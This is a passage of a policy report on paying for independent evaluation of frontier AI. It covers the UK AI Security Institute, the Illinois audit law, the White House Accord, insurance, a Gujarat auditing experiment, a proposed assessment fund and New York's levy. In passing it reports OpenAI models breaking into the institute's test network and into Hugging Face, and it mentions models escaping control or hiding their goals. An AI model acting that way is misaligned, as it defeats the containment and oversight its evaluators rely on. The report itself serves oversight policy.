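Reorganizations also take time. In July 2026 Britain's new government abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the Lords that any such change takes about 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. But AISI kept testing and publishing through the autumn, so the move doesn't seem to have stopped its work.

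Pay is harder to fix with a larger grant. Stein and colleagues give $122,000 as the salary of a cybersecurity analyst in the nuclear industry, which a government can usually match. Specialists in frontier models can earn several times that at an AI company. The British institute has attracted some of them anyway, probably because few other employers offer early access to rival companies' models and direct influence on a government. An institute that loses its access or stops publishing has less to offer, and some staff have left the American center. The House bill's cap on technical experts would limit hiring even if Congress provided more money.

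Political direction is milder in Britain than in the United States. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. An elected government is entitled to set a public body's priorities, but a minister who can choose the subjects can also steer an evaluator away from inconvenient ones without changing any results.

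The institute has become closer to the prime minister, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. This probably helps its findings reach people who can act on them, but it could also make the institute reluctant to embarrass a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The Treasury announced the £120 million in a package that also puts public money into British AI firms. So far AISI has kept publishing unwelcome results about large developers, including a report that OpenAI's newest models broke into the institute's hardest test network.

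Tax funding alone doesn't determine how independent an evaluator is. Both institutes are funded from taxes, and neither has much legal protection from ministers or the White House. A fixed term for the director, a multi-year budget and a legal duty to publish would each help protect their independence at little cost.

### Should taxpayers pay for it?

Another objection is that tax funding is unfair, because developers profit from their models and create the risks that testing guards against. If the government finds a fault before release, the developer gets the advice for free. The AI Security Institute counts helping companies improve their safety and security as part of its work. The subsidy, at most about $6 million per model, is tiny next to what the companies spend, which also means they hardly need it.

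The best argument for funding evaluations from taxes is that test results are a public good. Every hospital and bank can use a published finding, so none of them has enough reason to pay for it alone. American car safety testing works this way. As ABC News points out, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls at public expense and publishes the data.

Some of the benefit also goes to other countries. A minister said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the British institute shares information on AI capabilities with partners abroad and has agreements with the American center, Singapore's institute and others. Each government can therefore save money by relying on another's tests. This is efficient as long as someone keeps paying, but it gives every government a reason to spend too little. British taxpayers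 currently provide eight times as much as American ones, although most of the leading developers are American.

Public money can also pay for tests that no developer would buy. Kimi K3's developer had little reason to hire a British or American evaluator to compare the model with its rivals, and would not have had to pay a charge on domestic companies. Taxes can also fund research on testing methods, such as AISI's measurements of token limits. This research improves everyone's evaluations, but developers have little reason to pay for it because competitors can copy it.

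The reply depends on the results being published, however. For its first two years, the British institute shared its results mainly with government and the companies. It released its first public overview in December 2025, and the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) gave transparency and public understanding as reasons for doing so. Secret results can still protect people if officials act on them, and instructions for building a weapon should stay secret. But hospitals and banks cannot act on unpublished findings, and voters cannot tell whether the government ignored them.

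Governments can also fund a public good without using general taxation. They can pay for the same tests through a levy on developers, like the one that will fund New York's new AI office, and publish the same results. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. Taxes could sensibly fund research, shared test networks and evaluations of models from abroad, while developers pay for evaluations of their own models, because they create the need for these evaluations and get much of the benefit.

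## Auditors hired by the developer: the Illinois law and the White House Accord

The simplest way to make developers pay is to have each one hire its own auditor. Illinois will require this from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House they will do it by the end of 2026.

### What Illinois requires

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Similar laws in California and New York mostly rely on companies to assess themselves and publish the results. Illinois adds independent verification, as explained in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

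The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company is covered. The requirement doesn't apply to a startup that has raised billions from investors but sells little, even if its model is just as capable.

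Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act, which requires it to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models it runs internally.

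The audit therefore mainly checks whether a developer follows the framework it wrote, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. If the developer commits to a deep evaluation in its framework, the auditor has to check that it took place but doesn't have to repeat it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

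The developer chooses the auditor, pays it and may replace it the next year. The Act bars each party from having a financial interest in the other, and bars the developer from making the payment, or its size, depend on the result. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year can still meet both conditions. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, or stop the auditor from selling the developer other services. By contrast, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies and keep full editorial control.

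Auditors don't need a license, but they do need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few specialists. Auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

The Act gives auditors a stronger right of access than METR, which depends on invitations. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. But the access clause does not mention weights, activations or any right to query the model. An auditor could argue that checking a claim about a model requires the model itself, and a developer could reply that its test records are enough. The developer may also require auditors to work on its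 premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must explain them as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy, although the Act allows for the possibility that they will obtain a full one. Readers will at least learn who did the audit, what information the auditors reviewed, what conflicts of interest they had and how they managed them.

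### The price of an audit and the price of skipping one

The Act contains no estimate of what an audit will cost. The rough prices from Brundage and colleagues and the four-month costing above give some idea of the burden on the smallest company the law covers, one with revenue of just over $500 million.

| Kind of audit | Estimated cost | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Limited assurance (AAL-1) | $300,000–$600,000 | 0.06–0.12% |
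| Moderate assurance (AAL-2) | $1 million or more | 0.2% or more |
| Four months, white-box, 100 billion active parameters | $1.0–$2.1 million | 0.2–0.4% |
| Four months, white-box, 1 trillion active parameters | $3.1–$6.4 million | 0.6–1.3% |

An audit of policies and records would probably fall in the first two rows of the table. A company of this size could afford even the most expensive audit listed, and most frontier developers are far larger.

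A developer that fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, so it could pay less in fines than a deep audit would cost. Only the attorney general can sue. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, and few large companies would openly refuse an audit. But the fine gives them no reason to buy a thorough one, since a cheap audit can also satisfy the law.

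Developers will pay the state as well. From 2027 the emergency management agency will divide the cost of administering the Act among the large developers and charge them for any deficit from earlier years. The levy is small and rises automatically with the agency's costs. But the agency will mainly collect disclosures, review incident reports and publish an annual summary, so the levy won't pay for anyone to evaluate models.

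### What the six companies promised the White House

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

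The document is two pages long and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date. (The statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Elon Musk runs both.)

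The companies therefore have to hire an auditor a month before they need standards for the auditor to apply. This might be useful if the auditor's advice improves the standards, but an auditor that helps write them will later judge its own work.

That is one of the conflicts of interest that worry Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could keep their promise with audits of very different quality. One might agree with its auditor on a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, and customers might then take the favorable report as an endorsement of the whole system. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being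 undercut by careless ones. Both commentators would probably gain from rules that favor established firms, but the gap they describe in the Accord is real.

Stan adds that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by engaging an auditor on December 31 and receiving the report two years later, and it would break no law if it hired no auditor at all.

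None of the six appears to have named an auditor in the first days after the announcement. Because the Accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, some may try to count existing arrangements, such as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI or METR's team at Anthropic. Neither is an audit of a company's controls as a whole, and Anthropic cannot hire METR in the usual sense because METR takes no payment from AI companies.

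### The case for developer-pays contracts

The company that creates the risk and profits from the model pays for these contracts, so they need no public budget. If each of the six companies bought one four-month audit of a model with 1 trillion active parameters, they would spend $19 million to $38 million in total, which is two to four times the American center's whole budget.

Spending on audits can also grow with the models. A developer and its auditor can agree on a new price every year, whereas Britain fixed its institute's budget for four years at a time. The developer can supply the computing from its own chips. A contract can also specify the auditor's access, which gives the auditor a better claim to see the weights than a non-profit that depends on the company's goodwill.

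Under both arrangements, the developer decides whether spending on audits grows. The Illinois law sets how often a company needs an audit but not how thorough it must be, and the Accord sets neither. When models become more expensive to examine, a developer can keep its bill constant by proposing a narrower audit, and its auditor may accept to keep the contract. A legal minimum for tests, access and staff time would solve much of this problem, though regulators would have to update it often.

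### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A harder problem is that a developer can choose the auditor most likely to approve it. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes this argument against proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under these proposals, the government would set safety outcomes and license private IVOs, which would compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Supporters argue that legislators understand the technology less well than the companies do, and that private verifiers can keep up with it while fixed rules go out of date.

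Weil reports that a Connecticut law from spring 2026 creates a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which failed, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from lawsuits over harm. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. If it passed, it might also replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois lets developers follow a federal law instead if its rules on audits and incident reporting are at least as strict.

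Weil objects that competition makes the usual conflict of interest worse, because a developer that compares verifiers will find the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, since the issuers of securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A legal shield adds to the problem by giving the developer a reason to do only what earns the certificate. Experimental evidence from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also supports the concern about letting firms choose and pay their own auditors.

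Supporters of licensing reply that the government can revoke the license of any IVO that is too lenient, so a verifier with several clients would risk its whole business by being too lenient with one. Weil answers that a government able to judge the verifiers' technical work and resist pressure from powerful firms would have little need for the verifiers.

This answer overstates the expertise needed, because checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than doing them all. A licensing body could repeat one audit a year in full for $3.1 million to $6.4 million, which even the American center's $10 million budget would cover. If it chose the audit at random after the verifiers had reported, every verifier would know that its own audit might be repeated.

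Weil's point about pressure is harder to answer. The American center has changed directors repeatedly and stopped publishing its research, so a body like it might not revoke the license of a verifier that large companies like. Revoking a license is also difficult in a small market. Connecticut will approve at most five IVOs, and closing one could leave developers waiting for an audit. Fines, or a ban on working for a particular client, would be easier to use.

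Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private certifier that manufacturers pay to test their products and whose mark appears on billions of them. Weil replies that UL earned its reputation while it answered to fire insurers, who backed its founding in 1894 because they lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Having manufacturers pay works today because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. Much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who aren't customers. Large business customers may still demand good audits of risks to themselves, such as an agent that leaks their data, but they have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model helps strangers build weapons.

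### Insurers as evaluators

Weil would instead require every frontier developer to carry liability insurance. An insurer pays more in claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the client if it overestimates it, so it has a reason to evaluate accurately. It could hire specialists or pay an independent firm to do the work. The proposal follows the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate cars, for instance on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Nearly every state requires drivers to carry insurance, so the insurers pay when the ratings are wrong.

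The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't have to judge any model. Each policy would cover all of a developer's operations for a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't tell how dangerous a model was, so a developer could lower its premium by allowing a deeper evaluation. This incentive would partly solve the problem of access.

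Lack of historical data doesn't have to stop insurers from covering a new risk. They covered satellite launches before they had a record of satellite losses to base prices on, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and they can set it high at first.

The approach depends on the courts, however. If nobody can prove which model helped a criminal, or if the developer isn't legally responsible, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to test for that harm. The approach also makes less difference for the richest developers, which can already pay large claims themselves.

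### Rare and very large losses

Insurance works worst for the catastrophes that motivate many deep evaluations. An insurer can't lose more than its capital, so its expected cost is

> probability of the harm × the smaller of the harm and the insurer's capital

Suppose an insurer has $10 billion to pay claims on a policy, and a developer's models have a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, and the insurer bears all of it. If the models also have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, that adds $1 billion a year of expected damage, but the insurer bears only $10 million of it, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion.

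An evaluation that led the developer to halve the risk of catastrophe would be worth $500 million a year to society and $5 million to the insurer. A four-month audit of the larger model costs about $5 million, so the insurer might not buy even one. The assumed trillion dollars in damage is not extreme, since Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

Weil acknowledges this limit and says that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The main reply is that many precautions reduce both kinds of risk. Better containment during tests would have helped prevent OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, and would also help against a model that was trying to escape for good. This argument is reasonable for containment, monitoring and security, but weaker for tests of whether a model hides its goals or can help design a new virus, because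 those tests may do little to reduce ordinary insurance claims.

Weil therefore adds other measures. Insurers would have to disclose their assessments and would be liable for false ones, and a public body would oversee the risks that premiums don't reflect. Courts could impose punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the catastrophe that almost happened. The government could also share the largest losses, as it does under its terrorism insurance program, which caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. That would help victims, but it would give insurers no further reason to evaluate, because taxpayers would bear those losses instead.

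Shared liability would do more to encourage evaluation. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators all contribute after an accident at any reactor. If six AI developers were each liable for another $10 billion in the example above, the money at stake would rise from $10 billion to $70 billion. That is only 7% of the trillion-dollar loss, but each developer would have a reason to pay for tests of its rivals' models as well as its own.

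## Auditors paid from a common pool: the experiment in Gujarat

A two-year experiment on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat is the closest thing to a test of a common pool, where an independent body picks and pays the evaluators. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors filed about 80% fewer false readings when the factories no longer chose or paid them, and that the factories then polluted less.

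### When factories chose their auditors

In the mid-1990s the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants (Pande and Datla, 2016, *Fighting Pollution with Data*). Farmers sued over pollution, and in 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered many of the dirtiest plants to get an outside audit every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution from the plant's chimneys and waste pipes, and reported to the plant and the board.

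Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as developers will in Illinois. The other rules for auditors looked strict. A team needed a new certificate every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year and could lose its certificate for a false report. Auditing firms could not sell consulting to the plants they audited. The Illinois law on AI audits has no such ban.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or $480 at 50 rupees to the dollar. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors sold reports for as little as 10,000 rupees, so they were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were too unreliable to act on. In 2005 a group of plant owners sued unsuccessfully to end the scheme because the board never used the reports.

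### What the researchers changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
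2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the auditor's reading with the repeat reading for each pollutant:

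> error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

The researchers averaged each auditor's errors separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

Plants under the new system paid nothing, because the researchers had raised the money for the pool. The experiment therefore tested central payment but not whether an industry would agree to fund such a pool.

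### False readings and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. The results for dust from boiler chimneys were especially bad. Auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. The auditors were evidently making up readings that were legal but not suspiciously low.

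Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some cheating remained under the new system, where auditors reported 39% of plants as just under the dust limit and the colleges found 14% there. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the whole difference.

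About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also affect the estimate, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

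The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions. These plants were the most likely to be penalized if auditors reported accurately. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

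### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them one at a time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If only the fee had gone up, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the plants. If the board had only repeated some readings, an auditor would still have gained customers from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would have done little if the fee had been too low to pay for measurements.

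Higher pay alone was probably not enough, because taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. The bonus for accuracy seems to have helped. At plants under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the researchers introduced the bonus everywhere at once, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

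An Italian reform gives better evidence on the choice of auditor. Mayors used to pick the accountants who checked their town's budget. From the end of 2012, the government drew them at random, without changing the rules on their pay. Each town switched when its previous auditor's term happened to end, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. After the switch, towns spent 9% more on repaying debt and improved their budget surplus by 8%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The share of auditors who got a second term in the same town fell from 57% to 1%.

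Taking away the choice of auditor therefore probably helps even without repeat checks or bonuses. But the reform isn't a pure test of random assignment, because it also brought in thousands of new auditors and practically ended reappointment. Vannutelli also measured the towns' finances, not whether the auditors' reports were true. The reform was partly reversed in 2019, when large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

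Gujarat kept only part of the scheme. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. But as of 2019 the board had not introduced repeat on-site readings, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organization that supported the study. The reason may be a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Two other states considered the scheme but did not adopt it. India's 2025 national rules also assign auditors at random, but they let officials overrule an auditor and don't require anyone to publish the reports, as Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains.

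*The plumbing of third party audits*, a 2017 blog post, had predicted this kind of difficulty. It argues that the experiment worked because committed researchers supervised the repeat readings, and that weak public bodies could not sustain such a demanding system. This objection is serious when there are thousands of factories to audit, but it matters much less for frontier AI, where a fund would supervise perhaps a dozen audits a year.

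### From chimneys to frontier models

The small number of frontier developers makes other parts of the design harder to copy. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in the Gujarat experiment each year, and Italy has more than 150,000 registered accountants. Random assignment works well in markets of that size because a plant or a mayor can't guess which auditor will come next. If only four or five groups can do a white-box evaluation, each developer will soon know all of them. Some evaluators also specialize, so there might be only two to choose from for a biological weapons test.

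Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as financial auditors do. Longer assignments would suit frontier models, though they also give the auditor and the developer more time to become friendly. The researchers note that in a market with few auditors, each has more reason to protect its reputation, even when clients do the hiring, but they add that American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

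The lack of an agreed way to measure models is a bigger obstacle. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant in the same chimney and compare the two readings. But two honest evaluators of the same model may get very different results because one allowed more tokens or used a better scaffold. A fund could catch invented results by rerunning some tests with exactly the same settings, but this would not catch an evaluator who chose tests that were too easy or stopped looking when the evidence became awkward.

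A better substitute might be to plant something for the evaluator to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. AI researchers can already plant hidden behaviors in models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did to test auditing agents. A fund could mix such models into real assignments and pay a bonus for each planted behavior the evaluator reports. Developers would have to help prepare the models, and an evaluator who recognized a planted one could work harder on it than on the rest. Even so, the bonus would reward effort, which a fixed fee can't do.

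Accurate reports may also change behavior less in AI than they did in Gujarat. The dirtiest plants there cleaned up because the board could cut off their electricity. AI developers face at most fines in Illinois and no penalties under the White House Accord. Bad publicity would still put some pressure on developers if the fund could publish its findings.

### The AI Assessment Fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common pool for frontier AI. Each developer would pay in a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is what it spends on lasting assets such as chips and data centers. They suggest a share of 0.05%, and donors could add more. The fund would choose and pay the assessors.

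They estimate that this would cost each leading company about $10 million to $50 million a year, which is 0.05% of capital spending that ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. These figures are already out of date. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists what four large technology companies, as of October 2026, expected to spend that year.

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
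|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $98–103 million |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $68–73 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 spending of five technology giants at up to $828 billion, which would bring the fund even more, up to $414 million. All these totals are too high for the proposal as written, because they cover everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses. If only half of the four companies' spending counted as general-purpose AI, the fund would still get about $180 million a year, more than twice the British institute's budget.

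The full $360 million to $370 million would buy between 56 and 119 four-month audits of the larger model costed earlier. Each audit takes two person-years, so the fund would need 112 to 238 full-time auditors. That could be most of the people in the world who now do this work, so the fund would run out of auditors before it ran out of money. A rate of around 0.01% would pay for most or all of the 14 audits a year considered earlier for the British institute. The fund could spend the rest on training more auditors, or charge the companies less.

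The fund would also have grown quickly. Four companies' capital spending in 2026 is nearly three times what it was two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). By the costing above, a four-month audit costs about three times as much for a model ten times as large, so the fund would have kept up even if models had grown tenfold in those two years. If investors lost patience and companies cut spending, the same formula would reduce the fund's income, while the models already built would be just as dangerous, so the fund would need to save some money in good years.

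### Who would run the fund, and who would join

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already has a small research fund, should recruit the founding members and provide the first money. They don't say who would appoint the board, and the Forum could easily end up choosing it if it takes on both roles.

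Even an independent board would worry about losing a large contributor. Amazon would provide about 30% of the money from the four companies in the table, about twice the most that financial auditors try to accept from any one client. Binding pledges for several years would reduce the pressure, and so would choosing assessors at random. The proposal doesn't include random selection, repeat checks or bonuses for accuracy, so it keeps the central payment from Gujarat but leaves out much of what may have made the experiment work. It does call for a second person to check each assessor's work and for a protected channel to report interference.

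A voluntary fund also invites free-riding, since Amazon could save $110 million a year by staying out. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate against assessors, but a voluntary fund can do no more than expel them, which would lose the fund money and might be what they want. Even though audits were compulsory in the Gujarat experiment and the official penalty for not filing was closure, about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year. Some of them had shut down or said the rule didn't cover them. Making the audits free did not clearly increase the number that filed.

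Competition law is another problem, as Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge. If rivals together pay for most evaluations, they could hold down evaluators' fees or agree that none of them will face certain tests, and a court might treat either as collusion. Each company's contributions could also reveal its spending plans to the others. An independent administrator who sets the fees and keeps each company's figures private would lower the risk. A law that created the fund would lower it further, and could make payment compulsory, as the levies in New York and the European Union do.

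Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. The direct cost is small. If six new auditors spent a month learning a developer's systems, their time would cost $100,000 to $250,000 at the pay assumed earlier. A developer may worry more that the departing team will take its secrets to a rival. Rotation also achieves less when there are few firms to rotate among. Vannutelli cites research suggesting that this has limited its benefits in American financial auditing.

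### Capital spending, revenue or training compute

Capital spending is convenient because listed companies publish it and it rises as developers race to build larger models. But a charge based on it falls on whoever owns the data center. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so two of the developers that most need testing would pay much less than their share unless those companies passed the charge on. Capital spending also changes for reasons unrelated to risk. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries. That would have reduced the fund by $2.5 million, although no model became easier to test.

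Revenue is at least as easy to check, and it shows roughly what a company can afford. But like the Illinois threshold, a fee based on revenue would miss a rich laboratory with few sales, and it would charge Google for its search advertising unless the rules separated out AI products. Training compute is more closely related to what makes a model worth testing, and a fee based on it wouldn't depend on who owns the chips. But developers usually keep the figure secret, and it leaves out test-time compute.

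A charge on all of a developer's spending on computing for general-purpose AI, whether it owns or rents the chips, would avoid most of these problems. An accountant could check the spending against rental bills and the yearly cost of the company's own chips. Companies would still argue about how much of a shared data center to count, but financial auditors already settle similar questions when they divide a company's costs among its businesses.

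## Levies on technology companies in New York and the European Union

New York will begin charging frontier developers a levy on January 1, 2027, when its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and amendments to it the following March, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The levy is compulsory, unlike contributions to a voluntary fund, but none of the money will pay for testing models.

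### What section 1428 requires

The levy applies to the same large frontier developers as the Illinois audit rule, based on the same training compute and revenue thresholds. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers, charges them "pro rata shares" of all direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. Section 1428 of the Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share.

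The disclosure statement is little more than a registration form listing the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company renews it every two years or when something important changes.

The fines for violating section 1428 are small. After a hearing, the state can charge $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) for failing to file or to correct false information. For a company that doesn't pay its share on time, the penalty is "an amount equal to the assessments owed". That could mean the company pays double, but DWT reads it as recovery of the unpaid money, in which case paying late costs nothing extra. The ban on operating is a much bigger threat, but section 1428 attaches no larger fine to it, so the ban's force depends on whether the state would try to stop a company like Google from offering its models in New York.

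### What the levy does not fund

The Act requires developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk. It neither requires nor entitles the state to test models. As in Illinois, large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess their models. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Act sets no minimum for that involvement and leaves any outside testing to be arranged between the developer and whoever pays the evaluator.

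The state office will nevertheless receive some information that outsiders rarely see. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, each large developer must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These summaries are confidential, but the office can share them with other government bodies. The office must also review reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must file within 72 hours.

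The levy could probably pay for experts to review these documents, since that is part of administering the Act. METR's "relatively lightweight" review of Anthropic's risk report would have cost an estimated $24,000 to $60,000 in staff time. Doing the same for six developers four times a year would cost $0.6 million to $1.4 million. The reviewers would have less information than METR did, because METR read Anthropic's full internal report and the state will get a summary.

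The office can make rules that require more reporting and publication. According to DWT, the agency in charge of California's similar law has no such broad power. Compulsory testing would probably need a new law, which the office could suggest in its annual report. That report is due from January 2028 and must include any changes to the Act that the office recommends.

### The new office

The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Hochul asked the legislature for $21.2 million to run it in the financial year 2026-27 and got $10.4 million, according to the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report*. The legislature made this cut even though AI companies will pay at least part of the office's costs. A levy removes the cost to taxpayers as a reason to keep a supervisor small, but politicians still decide how much the supervisor may spend.

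Developers may not have to repay the full $10.4 million, because the financial year ends in March 2027, three months after the levy starts, and because DIGIT's responsibilities go beyond the RAISE Act. Asrow (2026), then the acting head of DFS, described DIGIT in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* as a stand-alone office, supported by DFS, for digital safety and the governance of technology in general. The Act allows the state to charge developers only for administering it, so DIGIT will have to separate that work from the rest, and developers will have a reason to check how it does so.

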